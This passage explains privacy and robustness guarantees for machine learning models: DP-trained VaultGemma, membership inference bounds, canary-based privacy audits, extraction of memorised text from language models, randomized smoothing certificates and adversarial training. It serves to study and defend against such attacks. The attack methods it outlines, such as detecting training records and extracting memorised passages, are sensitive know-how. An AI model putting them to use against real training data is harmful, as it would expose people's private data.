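No larger language model pretrained entirely with DP seems to have appeared in 2026. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), a description of Google's software for private training, reports DP fine-tuning of models with several billion parameters, but its example of private pretraining is still VaultGemma. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (November 2026) also used VaultGemma as its privately pretrained model. Fine-tuning with DP takes much less computation than private pretraining, but it protects only the fine-tuning data, and the model may already have memorised parts of its original training data.

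### What an attacker can learn

The number ε = 2 is easier to interpret as a limit on membership inference. An attack of this kind examines the trained model and guesses whether a particular sequence was in the training data. The models for which it guesses "yes" form a set of outputs, so the definition of DP gives

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε · false-positive rate + δ.

The true-positive rate is the probability that the attacker answers "yes" when the sequence was in the data, and the false-positive rate is the same probability when it was not. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) states the same limit as a limit on the power of a statistical test. For ε = 2 and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the true-positive rate is at most 7.4 per cent. This bound holds even if the attacker knows every other sequence and has unlimited computing power.

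Applying the definition to the guess "no" gives a second limit. Together, the two limits imply that an attacker who starts with even odds can be right at most 88 per cent of the time. If the attacker initially gives the sequence a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in the data, a "yes" can raise that chance to at most about 0.7 per cent.

Many private models have a much larger ε. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) cites results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, where private training reached only 60 per cent accuracy at an ε of about 1 and needed an ε of about 8 to exceed 80 per cent. At ε = 8, the factor e^ε is about 3,000, and the guarantee would allow an attack to detect 99.97 per cent of members at a false positive rate of 1 per cent.

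### The full curve of possible attacks

A single pair of ε and δ can be a poor summary of an algorithm's privacy. VaultGemma's δ is about one over the number of training sequences, so its guarantee alone would hardly rule out a mechanism that publishes one random sequence in full. Dwork and colleagues illustrated this flaw with their example of a published record. DP-SGD does not publish sequences in this way, but readers cannot tell that from ε and δ alone.

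Dong and colleagues therefore define f-DP, which uses a whole curve. For each false-positive rate α, f(α) is the lowest false-negative rate that any attack may achieve, where the false-negative rate is one minus the true-positive rate. An (ε,δ) guarantee is the special case in which

f(α) = max(0, 1 − δ − e^ε·α, e^−ε·(1 − δ − α)).

Another special case is Gaussian DP with parameter μ. Here, telling two neighbouring datasets apart is at least as hard as telling whether a single number came from a normal distribution with mean 0 or one with mean μ, both with variance 1. By the formula in *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019), the highest possible true-positive rate is then

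Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + μ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Dong and colleagues prove a central limit theorem for privacy: when an algorithm consists of many steps that each reveal very little, its curve approaches that of Gaussian DP. For T steps of DP-SGD, the parameter is approximately

μ = q·√(T·(e^(1/σ²) − 1)).

VaultGemma's settings give a μ of about 0.06. The table shows how far this curve is below the limit implied by ε = 2.

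| False-positive rate | Highest true-positive rate, ε = 8 | ε = 2 | Approximate curve for VaultGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.97% | 0.74% | 0.12% |
| 1% | 99.97% | 7.4% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 99.97% | 74% | 11% |

The reported ε is so much more pessimistic because δ is tiny, which means ε has to cover even outcomes with a probability of around one in 10 billion, in which the noise happens to leave a sequence unusually exposed. The normal approximation fails for such extreme events, so the last column does not replace the proved guarantee, but it gives a better idea of what an attacker could usually achieve.

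The curve also gives a much tighter stability bound. For the 0–1 loss, ε = 2 implies only that one sequence changes the expected loss on any example by at most 0.76. The approximate curve lowers this limit to about 0.02, the largest gap between its true-positive and false-positive rates.

### Comparing attacks with the proof

Privacy audits approach the same question from the other side. The auditor adds artificial records, known as canaries, to the training data, keeps similar ones out, and attacks the model to see whether it can tell them apart. Rearranging the limit on attacks gives

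ε ≥ ln((true-positive rate − δ)/false-positive rate).

If an attack detects 30 per cent of the canaries with 1 per cent false positives, ε must be at least 3.4, and a claim of ε = 2 is wrong. In practice, the auditor uses confidence limits for both rates. *SnapAudit* (2025) converts these limits into a lower bound on μ, and then converts that into a lower bound on ε. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) explains that audits can reveal bugs in software or proofs and indicate whether a proved bound is too loose. An audit cannot prove that an algorithm is private, since a better attack may exist.

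The worst-case proof for DP-SGD is fairly tight. Modi and colleagues report that audits have often found lower bounds on ε within about 30 per cent of the proved value. The first audits to get this close let the attacker choose a canary's gradient directly, which real attackers can rarely do. Later audits came almost as close with a fixed planted image and access only to the final model.

Modi and colleagues then try to reduce what such audits can detect by filtering out unusual records during DP-SGD training. The score used to filter a record depends on the other records only through the current private model, so neighbouring datasets remain neighbours after filtering and the proved ε does not change. The audited ε falls to about zero, with little loss of accuracy. Modi and colleagues caution that this shows resistance to known attacks but does not guarantee resistance to new ones.

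Audits of language models tend to find much less leakage than the proofs allow. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates an ε of about 0.09 for a billion-parameter model with a proved ε of 5. The gap is partly due to weak audits. The classic method trains a model many times, with and without a canary, which takes too much compute for a large language model. Auditors therefore insert many canaries into one training run. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) finds that this is still less powerful than using many runs, partly because the canaries interfere with one another.

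Better canaries help detect leakage. Mitchell and colleagues have a language model write fluent but improbable text, then fine-tune a model with 12 billion parameters on company emails mixed with 3,000 of these canaries. The attack measures how much fine-tuning increased the probability of each canary and compares these increases with those for 3,000 canaries that the model never saw. They can also detect canaries when the attacker sees only text generated by the fine-tuned model, by training a second model on that text and attacking it instead. Their main experiments fine-tune without DP, so they measure the leakage that DP is meant to prevent.

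An audit of this size would reveal little about VaultGemma. If the approximate curve is right, even the best attack would detect about 36 of 3,000 canaries at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. Random guessing would detect about 30, and chance could easily produce a difference that small.

### The unit of privacy

An audit can test whether ε is correct, but not whether the guarantee protects what people care about. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as SP 800-226, addresses this wider question. It gives the example of a vendor who promises that nobody can ever re-identify a person in a database. It uses a "differential privacy pyramid" to organize the factors that determine whether such a claim holds, and describes common ways a mathematically sound guarantee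 fails in practice.

For VaultGemma, the most important factor besides ε is the unit of privacy, which is a sequence rather than a document or a person. A long document fills several sequences, and Google's training mixture repeats some documents up to seven times, with each copy counted separately. By group privacy, seven copies have ε = 14, which allows the probability of an output to change by a factor of about 1.2 million. The approximate Gaussian DP curve is less alarming, because its parameter for k records is kμ. With 1 per cent false positives, an attack could detect text with seven copies about 3 per cent of the time. For someone whose emails fill 50 sequences, μ is about 3 and the detection rate rises to about 75 per cent. With 100 sequences, the guarantee gives almost no protection. Sinha and McKenna acknowledge that protecting all of a user's data together would be better where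 it is clear which data belong to whom.

Repetition also explains why another memorisation test gave a very different result from Google's. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, tested 14,460 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a large public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6 per cent of them exactly, compared with 10.9 per cent for Gemma 2 2B, which has the same training mixture but twice as many parameters. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8 per cent. The DP guarantee allows a model to learn text that many sequences share, so these results do not contradict it. They show that Google's finding of no memorisation applies to typical samples, most of which are hard to extract even from ordinary models. Diwan and colleagues do not know how often each passage occurs in VaultGemma's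 training data.

Sinha and McKenna explain that VaultGemma essentially cannot learn a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can generally supply one that occurs in many. A secret mentioned in many sequences can therefore leak even though each sequence is protected, and useful but rare facts are lost. Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts for 15 passes through the data. Without DP, it learned facts that occurred once per pass. At ε = 30, it learned a fact only if it occurred 60 times per pass, and at ε = 13 or below it did not learn even facts that occurred that often. These numbers would differ for a model trained with batches as large as VaultGemma's.

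DP-SGD also leaves some parts of a language model's development and use unprotected. VaultGemma's tokenizer comes from earlier Gemma models and is not private. Limiting the influence of each sequence gives some protection against poisoned training data, but none against changes to a prompt. The guarantee applies to the answers that models trained on neighbouring datasets give to the same prompt, so one model may still answer two almost identical prompts quite differently, just as a private image classifier may misclassify an adversarial example. The guarantee also does not cover the contents of the prompt, so if a doctor pastes in a patient's letter, the model can repeat it verbatim.

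## PixelDP and randomized smoothing: differential privacy applied to a test image

DP-SGD limits how much a model depends on any one training record, but not how much a prediction depends on the input. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) therefore applies DP to the input, treating a test image as the database and its pixels as the records. If a classifier's output is differentially private with respect to the pixels, a small change to them can change the output only slightly, which is what test-time robustness requires.

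Their method, PixelDP, produced the first certified radii for large networks on ImageNet, a standard set of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. A year later, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) replaced the privacy calculation with a tighter one and gave the method its present name, randomized smoothing.

### From private scores to a certificate

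Ordinary DP lets one record change in any way at all. Applied literally to an image, it would protect against an attacker who repaints a single pixel. Most attacks instead change many pixels slightly, so PixelDP measures the distance between two images by a p-norm. A randomised classifier satisfies (ε,δ)-PixelDP for changes of size up to L if the DP inequality holds with any image x and any altered version x + v, where ‖v‖_p ≤ L, in place of two neighbouring datasets. The classifier's output is a list of scores between 0 and 1, one for each class. Lecuyer and colleagues turn this property into a certificate in four steps:

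1. Make the scores private. Add normal noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel and run the network on the noisy image. For ε up to 1, the Gaussian mechanism gives (ε,δ)-PixelDP for changes with a 2-norm of up to L = σε/√(2 ln(1.25/δ)). Everything the network does to the noisy image is post-processing, so the guarantee holds for any network.
2. Bound the expected scores. Let s_k(x) be the average score of class k over the noise. The integral that turned DP into uniform stability also applies to a score, and gives s_k(x) ≤ e^ε · s_k(x + v) + δ.
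3. Check the margin. Let s_A and s_B be the two highest expected scores on the original image. On the altered image, class A still scores at least (s_A − δ)/e^ε, and every other class scores at most e^ε·s_B + δ. The label therefore cannot change if s_A > e^(2ε)·s_B + (1 + e^ε)δ.
4. Estimate the scores. No formula gives a neural network's expected scores, so average many noisy predictions and compute confidence limits. Use the lower limit for class A and the upper limits for the others in step 3.

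For example, with 300 noisy predictions and 10 classes, Hoeffding's inequality puts every class's average score within 0.10 of its expected value with 95 per cent confidence. The certified radius is the largest L for which the condition in step 3 holds.

Lecuyer and colleagues tested networks with ε = 1 and δ = 0.05. This δ would be far too large for a database, but it does little harm here. The prediction depends only on expected scores. An event with probability 0.05 can shift these scores by at most 0.05, and the margin condition allows for that shift. A certificate can be false only because of the sampling in step 4, and using more predictions makes this less likely.

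Repeating the prediction 300 times would normally increase ε through composition. That increase doesn't matter here because the image is not secret, so the averaged scores need not be private. DP is used only to prove that the scores change slowly as the image changes.

The certificate does not protect training records. Lecuyer and colleagues train their networks with ordinary methods, so a PixelDP model could memorise a patient's scan, and a membership inference attack could then detect that the scan was in the training set. Conversely, training with DP-SGD does not make a model satisfy PixelDP.

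Laplace noise gives a simpler certificate for the 1-norm. With noise of scale b, a change of size r has ε = r/b and δ = 0, so the label is safe for

r < (b/2)·ln(s_A/s_B).

For scores of 0.9 and 0.1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the radius is 0.39.

PixelDP can also add the noise after the network's first layer if that layer has a known Lipschitz constant, which takes the place of global sensitivity. Training would otherwise enlarge the first layer's weights until the noise had little effect, so Lecuyer and colleagues rescaled these weights to keep the constant at 1 or less. For ImageNet, they avoided retraining the classifier from scratch by adding the noise inside a small separate network that learns to reproduce its input, and placing that network in front of an existing classifier.

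### PixelDP's results

The table shows the percentage of ordinary, unaltered test images that the networks classified correctly. A larger L means more noise.

| Network | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 77.5 | 95.5 |
| Built for L = 0.1 | 68.3 | 87.0 |
| Built for L = 0.3 | 57.7 | 70.9 |
| Built for L = 1.0 | 37.7 | 44.3 |

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size. At a radius of 0.1 in the 2-norm, it was about 60 per cent on both datasets. A change of that size is very small, equivalent to altering 100 of the image's colour values by 0.01 each on a scale from 0 to 1.

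Actual attacks did much less damage than the proof allows. An attack of size 0.5 reduced the unprotected ImageNet model's accuracy to 11 per cent, while the network built for L = 0.1 stayed above 60 per cent. However, a better attack might do more damage, which only the certificate rules out.

PixelDP's results for the ∞-norm were weak. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, an earlier certified defence had reached a certified accuracy of 91.6 per cent when every pixel could change by 0.1. Changing every pixel by 0.1 gives a 2-norm of 2.8, as calculated earlier. PixelDP achieved the same certified accuracy only up to a 2-norm of 0.19.

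A certificate typically took 300 noisy predictions, which raised the time per image from 0.01 to 0.42 seconds. About 25 predictions were enough to find the most likely label without certifying it.

### The tight radius for Gaussian noise

Cohen and colleagues start with any base classifier f. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f gives most often when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to the image x. Let p_A be the probability that f gives a noisy copy of x the most common label, A, and p_B the probability of the runner-up, B. Whether an adversary can change g's label by adding v to x depends on how far v can lower p_A and raise p_B.

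This is a problem in hypothesis testing. The noisy copies of x that f labels A form a set with probability p_A. Adding v moves the centre of the noise from x to x + v, and in the worst case f's set is the one that loses the most probability from this move. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the worst set consists of the points z where the density around x + v is smallest relative to the density around x. For normal noise, this ratio is

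exp(v·(z − x)/σ² − ‖v‖²/(2σ²)),

which depends only on how far z lies in the direction of v. The worst set is therefore everything on one side of a plane perpendicular to v.

To have probability p_A, this set must extend Φ⁻¹(p_A) standard deviations from x in the direction of v, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. Moving the centre by r = ‖v‖ brings it r/σ standard deviations closer to the plane, so the probability of A is still at least

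Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ).

By the same argument, the probability of B is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). A stays ahead as long as the first expression exceeds the second, which gives the certified radius

R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The proof holds for any f. It can be a neural network of any size or a procedure that trains a model on noisy data, which is how smoothing can also defend against data poisoning.

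Cohen and colleagues also prove that the radius is tight. For any larger change to the input, some base classifier has the same p_A and p_B but gives a different smoothed prediction. For a linear classifier, the radius equals the distance to the decision boundary. The ill patient in the logistic regression example had a score of 0.5 and a weight vector of length 5, so the plane where the score is zero lay 0.1 away. If σ = 0.5, the noise gives the score a standard deviation of 2.5, so p_A = Φ(0.2) = 0.58 and R = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

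### Why the privacy calculation gave a smaller radius

Suppose σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, and the base classifier gives its predicted label a score of 1 and the others 0, so expected scores equal probabilities. The tight radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. With δ = 0.05, the largest ε that PixelDP's condition permits is 0.98, which gives a radius of 0.5 × 0.98/2.54 = 0.19. Choosing the best δ hardly changes this radius.

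At a distance of 0.19, PixelDP's inequalities allow the probability of A to fall to 0.32 and that of B to rise to 0.32. The exact limits are 0.81 for A and 0.19 for B, so the label remains A by a wide margin.

Most of the difference comes from the textbook formula for the Gaussian mechanism, which is fairly accurate for the tiny values of δ used to protect databases but greatly overstates the noise needed at δ = 0.05. For a change of size 0.19 and ε = 0.98, the exact δ is about 0.001 rather than 0.05. With exact values, PixelDP's condition gives the largest radius at ε = 0. There, δ is the largest difference that the change can make to the probability of any event, 2Φ(r/(2σ)) − 1, and the condition requires only that p_A − p_B exceed 2δ. This allows δ to be as large as 0.4 and raises the radius to 0.52.

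The remaining difference arises because a single pair of ε and δ only coarsely summarizes two overlapping normal distributions. The bound it gives must hold for every event, whereas the hypothesis-testing argument uses the exact limit for events with probabilities p_A and p_B.

| Method | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| PixelDP's condition, δ = 0.05 | 0.19 |
| PixelDP's condition, exact δ for normal noise | 0.52 |
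| Rényi divergence | 0.52 |
| Hypothesis testing | 0.64 |

The third row uses a bound that Li and colleagues published in 2018. The Rényi divergence of order α between two normal distributions with centres r apart is αr²/(2σ²), and post-processing cannot increase it. The most common label can change only if the divergence between the two label distributions exceeds a threshold that depends on p_A and p_B. The label therefore stays the same for any r that keeps αr²/(2σ²) below this threshold.

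### Smoothing as an enforced Lipschitz constant

The usual way to certify a network without noise is the margin rule derived earlier from Lipschitz continuity. *From Approximation to Emergence* states it separately for each wrong class j. If the correct class's score exceeds class j's by m_j, and this difference is L_j-Lipschitz in the input, the certified radius is the smallest m_j/L_j over all wrong classes.

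A useful L_j is hard to find for a large network. The simplest method multiplies the constants of all the layers. If each of 20 layers can at most double a distance, the product is about a million, and a lead of 0.6 certifies a radius of less than one millionth. The true constant may be far smaller, because the layers are unlikely to all stretch the same input change as much as they can.

Smoothing imposes a Lipschitz constant on the classifier instead of calculating one. Cohen and colleagues cite a 2019 result that Φ⁻¹(p) is always 1/σ-Lipschitz in the image, where p is the probability of a given label under the noise. In the example, the scores Φ⁻¹(p_A) and Φ⁻¹(p_B) are 1.28 and −1.28, so the lead is 2.56. Each score has a Lipschitz constant of 2, so the lead can shrink at a rate of at most 4. Dividing 2.56 by 4 gives the tight radius of 0.64 again.

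More noise lowers the constant but also destroys information. Lecuyer and colleagues found that certified accuracy was close to zero unless the network also saw noise during training. Without it, the network has never seen anything like the noisy images that it must classify. Even with such training, accuracy falls as σ grows. Cohen and colleagues obtained these results on ImageNet, choosing the best σ for each radius:

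| Radius (2-norm) | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images | Best σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% | 1.00 |

A change of size 1 could alter 1,000 colour values by about 0.03 each.

Estimating p_A takes a lot of computation. Cohen and colleagues classify 100 noisy copies to guess the most common label, then another 100,000 to find a lower confidence limit for p_A. They use 1 − p_A as the upper limit for p_B, which simplifies the formula for the radius to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The chance of a false certificate is at most 0.1 per cent per image. One ImageNet certificate took 110 seconds on the hardware of the time. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the certified radius is only 3.8σ, because the sample could have missed a rare error.

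Predicting without a certificate is much faster. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds, but the procedure abstained on 12 per cent of images because the vote was too close. An adversary can exploit this with a change just inside the certified radius, which can bring the vote so close to a tie that the procedure abstains, even though the correct label would still win with enough copies.

### Contributions from privacy theory since 2019

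The tight radius can be proved without differential privacy, but privacy theory is still useful for choosing what noise to add and for analysing classifiers that process an image more than once.

Robustness and DP have the same form when written in terms of Rényi divergence. Pinot and colleagues conclude that noise mechanisms from privacy research can serve as defences against adversarial attacks, and that researchers might be able to test privacy with slightly modified frameworks for testing adversarial robustness.

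Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Assessment of Randomized Smoothing Mechanisms for Certifying Adversarial Robustness*, use privacy theory to examine whether another kind of noise would work better than normal noise. They measure noise by the expected size of the largest change it makes to any pixel. They prove how much noise any mechanism must add by adapting lower bounds on the amount of data needed to compute averages privately. For robustness in both the 2-norm and the ∞-norm, normal noise is within a factor of order √(ln d) of the minimum, where d is the number of values in the image. For the ∞-norm, a version of the exponential mechanism that seems a natural choice exceeds the minimum by a factor of order √d.

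*Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) returns to DP to combine several noisy steps. It uses f-DP, which replaces ε and δ with a trade-off curve covering all possible attacks. If f is the curve for changes of size r, then the altered image still has label A with probability at least f(1 − p_A) and label B with probability at most 1 − f(p_B). Requiring the first probability to be at least as large as the second gives exactly the radius of Cohen and colleagues when the noise is normal. PixelDP's guarantee was therefore loose because it described privacy by ε and δ, not because it used DP.

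The advantage of this derivation is adaptive composition. A classifier can take a first noisy look at the image, decide what matters, and choose its second look accordingly. Two steps with noise σ₁ and σ₂ have the same certificate as a single step with noise σ, where

1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂².

For a total of σ = 0.5, using σ₁ = 1 for the first noisy copy of the image leaves σ₂ = 0.58 for the second. Adapting the second copy to the first does not weaken the certificate, since a suitably weighted average of two independent noisy copies would give the same total σ. Several earlier methods that adjusted the noise to each test image lacked a valid proof. Altering the image might change the noise used, so a certificate computed with the original noise need not apply.

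Lyu and colleagues use the first look to compute a mask that fades out unimportant pixels. This helps against an adversary who may change every pixel by up to r. If the mask keeps a tenth of the pixels, the 2-norm of the largest possible change falls by a factor of √10, and the noise in the second look can fall by the same factor, from 0.58 to 0.18. The mask has no such advantage if the adversary's change is limited in 2-norm, because the adversary could concentrate the whole change on the remaining pixels.

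On a specially designed version of CIFAR-10, the mask raised ordinary accuracy by up to 15 percentage points compared with standard smoothing. On ImageNet it raised certified accuracy by at most 1.6 points.

*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to a long series of steps. A diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, starts from pure noise and moves slightly towards the test image at each step. Each move is a Gaussian mechanism. A privacy filter keeps a running total of the privacy loss for each pixel and stops using the image once the total reaches a preset limit. The classifier then labels the finished picture, with the same certified radius as for one noisy copy with standard deviation σ.

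### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Shpilevskiy and colleagues compare their method with two earlier ones that also remove the noise with diffusion models. The first removes it in one step. The second, DensePure, takes many steps, and the version shown chooses a label by a vote over five denoised images. The classifier is 88.6 per cent accurate without noise. The table gives the share of ImageNet images for which each method certifies the correct label at radius zero, which means that the smoothed prediction is correct with statistical confidence.

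| Method | σ = 1.0 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step denoising | 62.0% | 38.4% | 26.8% |
| DensePure, five votes | 61.6% | 45.6% | 31.2% |
| Adaptive diffusion, five votes | 60.4% | 46.8% | 32.0% |

The test used only 250 images, so the adaptive method's lead over DensePure at σ = 1.5 amounts to three images. The drop in accuracy from noise is much clearer. At σ = 1.0, the share of images for which even the best method certifies the correct label is about 27 percentage points below the classifier's accuracy without noise.

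*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports far higher certified accuracy for the 1-norm. On CIFAR-10, it reports 86.1 per cent at radius 0.5 and 81.0 per cent at radius 3, compared with 69.8 and 29.2 per cent for the best earlier method it tested. Certification is also nearly ten times as fast. The method replaces much of the sampling with a calculation on a linear approximation of the network around each image. Its results therefore depend on how good that approximation is, whereas the standard certificate requires no assumption about the network.

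Other researchers avoid noise by designing networks with a small Lipschitz constant. *LipNeXt* (2026) extends this approach to models with a billion parameters. Its certificates are deterministic, so they have no sampling error and do not require thousands of noisy predictions per image. The paper argues that even a 0.1 per cent chance of a false certificate is too high for security-critical uses. Lecuyer and colleagues point out that an attacker can increase this chance only by submitting the same altered image many times or by controlling the random numbers.

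### Dimension, other norms and changes that no norm describes

A 2-norm certificate implies a much weaker one for the ∞-norm. If each of d values changes by r, the change has a 2-norm of r√d, so the certified radius must be divided by √d. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so √d is about 388. A 2-norm radius of 0.64 then guarantees that the prediction stays the same only if no value changes by more than about 0.0016, which is less than half of one step on the usual 0–255 brightness scale.

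Higher resolution does not solve this problem. Cohen and colleagues show that doubling an image's height and width allows twice as much noise, because averaging each block of four pixels halves the noise. The certified 2-norm radius doubles, but so does √d, so the permitted change per pixel stays the same. Lyu and colleagues cite proofs that the factor √d is unavoidable for a large family of noise distributions. Masking reduces the factor's effect only when the image can be classified from a small part of it.

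Some of the difficulty may come from geometry rather than the method. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes a theorem about points spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions. Even if a classifier is highly accurate, most points are within a distance of order Φ⁻¹(accuracy)/√d of a point it misclassifies. For 99 per cent accuracy and d = 150,000, this distance is about 0.006, ignoring constants. The book cautions that the theorem does not prove robust image classification is impossible, because real images are not spread evenly over a sphere.

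Norms are also a poor measure of how different two images look. If a vertical white line, one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall, moves one pixel to the right on a black background, 20 pixels turn black and 20 turn white. This change has a 2-norm of √40, or about 6.3, which is more than twice the largest radius in the 2019 ImageNet results, although most people would not notice it. A small sticker on a stop sign alters few pixels but can change each of them completely, which also gives a large 2-norm. An attacker can therefore easily exceed the certified radius by moving or rotating an object, or by putting a sticker on it.

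## Image classifiers trained for one property and tested for the other

Randomized smoothing can certify any classifier, regardless of how it was trained. Two other common methods change the training itself, adversarial training for test-time robustness and DP-SGD for privacy. In experiments on image classifiers, adversarial training usually also makes training records easier to detect. Private training can make a classifier more or less robust, depending on the settings.

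### Robust overfitting

Adversarial training minimises the average, over the training examples (x, y), of

max over ‖v‖ ≤ r of ℓ(w; x + v, y),

where w stands for the network's weights. One has to search for the maximum, usually by projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from a random point within distance r of the image and repeatedly changes every pixel by a small step in the direction that increases the loss. Whenever the total change exceeds r, PGD returns to the nearest permitted image. Researchers also use PGD to test finished models. A model's robust accuracy is the share of images that it classifies correctly even after the attack, and its robust error is the remaining share. Unlike certified accuracy, robust accuracy may be too optimistic, since a better attack could find more errors.

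Training an ordinary image classifier for longer usually does not make it worse on new images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that longer adversarial training can increase the robust error on new images. On CIFAR-10, with r equal to eight steps on the 0–255 brightness scale, the robust test error fell to 43.2 per cent soon after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate. It then rose to 51.4 per cent, while the robust error on the training images kept falling. They found this pattern, which they call robust overfitting, on all four datasets they tested.

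| Dataset | r (∞-norm) | Lowest robust test error | Final robust test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0 | 45.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2 | 51.4 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 71.9 | 78.6 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7 | 85.5 |

The lowest errors slightly understate the true error because Rice and colleagues used the test set to pick the best point in training. But even choosing among 200 versions of the CIFAR-10 model with independent errors would account for only about 1.4 of the 8.2 percentage points.

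Stopping early worked as well as several years of improvements to the method. TRADES, a well-known variant that also penalises differences between the predictions for the original and the altered image, had a reported robust error of 43.4 per cent. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its error was 50.6 per cent, so its apparent advantage over basic adversarial training came from stopping early. They also tried heavier weight penalties, several ways of varying the training images, and adding unlabelled images. Only adding unlabelled images did better than early stopping, and only sometimes.

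### Why the worst-case loss is less stable

Algorithmic stability offers a possible explanation. The stability proof of Hardt and colleagues for stochastic gradient descent (SGD) assumes that the gradient changes gradually as the weights move. The adversarial loss violates this assumption, because a tiny change in the weights can change which perturbation is the worst. A logistic classifier with a single weight w shows how. By the formula derived earlier for linear classifiers, its worst-case loss is

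ln(1 + exp(−(y·w·x − r|w|))).

The best attack moves x in one direction if w is positive and in the opposite direction if w is negative. The slope of the loss therefore jumps by r at w = 0.

Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, limit the size of such jumps. Suppose that the gradient of the ordinary loss changes at a rate of at most s as the weights move and at most k as the input moves. The worst perturbed inputs for two weight vectors w and w′ both lie within r of x, so they are at most 2r apart. The gradients of the adversarial loss at w and w′ therefore differ by at most

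s‖w − w′‖ + 2kr.

In the example with one weight, k is 1/2 near w = 0, so the second term is exactly the jump of r.

In the original proof, two runs of SGD that draw the same example cannot move further apart if the loss is convex. Now a step of size a can drive them apart by up to 2akr. After T steps, the uniform stability is at most

L·(2kr + 2L/n)·(a₁ + … + a_T),

where L again bounds the length of the gradient. With L = 1, n = 10,000 and one pass through the data with a step size of 0.01, the term with n contributes 0.02, as it did without an adversary. If r = 8/255 and k = 1, the new term contributes 6.3, which makes the bound vacuous for losses between 0 and 1. Collecting more data does not reduce this term.

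According to Xiao and colleagues, Xing and colleagues applied a general bound for non-smooth losses to adversarial training in 2021. Its extra term is of order L²a√T, about 1 in this example, so the bound is tighter here. But it does not depend on r, so it does not show why the problem disappears when the permitted perturbations are very small. Xiao and colleagues also prove a lower bound that grows as r√T, so some instability is unavoidable when running SGD on such a loss.

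Their analysis also indicates when to stop. Longer training lowers the training loss but allows a larger generalisation gap. Let A be the sum of all the step sizes and D the distance from the starting weights to the best ones. The part of their error bound that depends on A is

D²/A + (2L²/n + 2Lkr)·A,

which is smallest at A = D/√(2L²/n + 2Lkr). For L = D = k = 1 and n = 10,000, the best A is 71 without an adversary but only 4 with r = 8/255. This fits the success of early stopping. It doesn't prove that instability causes robust overfitting, because the losses of neural networks are not convex and an upper bound only limits how large the gap can be.

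### Restoring stability

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond*, remove the extra term by changing the algorithm. They keep a second set of weights, u, add (p/2)‖w − u‖² to the average adversarial loss, and alternate between two steps:

1. Hold u fixed and run SGD on w to reduce the total.
2. Move u part of the way towards w.

The added term does not change the best solution, because it is zero when u = w. But it makes the problem in step 1 strongly convex, so replacing a record moves the exact minimiser by at most 2L/(np). This is the bound derived earlier for regularised logistic regression, and it doesn't require a smooth loss. Step 2 reduces the Moreau envelope, the lowest total that step 1 could reach for each u. The envelope is smooth even though the adversarial loss is not, so an argument like that of Hardt and colleagues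 applies. The resulting stability bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n. It also covers non-convex losses if p is large enough to outweigh their downward curvature.

The guarantee requires step 1 to come very close to the minimum. In the convex case this takes on the order of n² steps, or 2.5 billion for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, far more than a normal training run.

In shorter runs the method still stopped the late decline in robust accuracy on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but the improvement in the final result was modest. Xiao and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 models with AutoAttack, a standard collection of four attacks. The method raised robust accuracy from 50.8 to 51.7 per cent with the basic adversarial loss and from 51.9 to 55.2 per cent with the TRADES loss. Adding images with machine-generated labels raised it by about 7.5 points, with or without the new method. Averaging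 the weights over the course of training, an older and simpler technique, works about as well in practice as the new method. It corresponds to letting p approach zero, where the stability guarantee no longer holds.

### Membership inference against robust models

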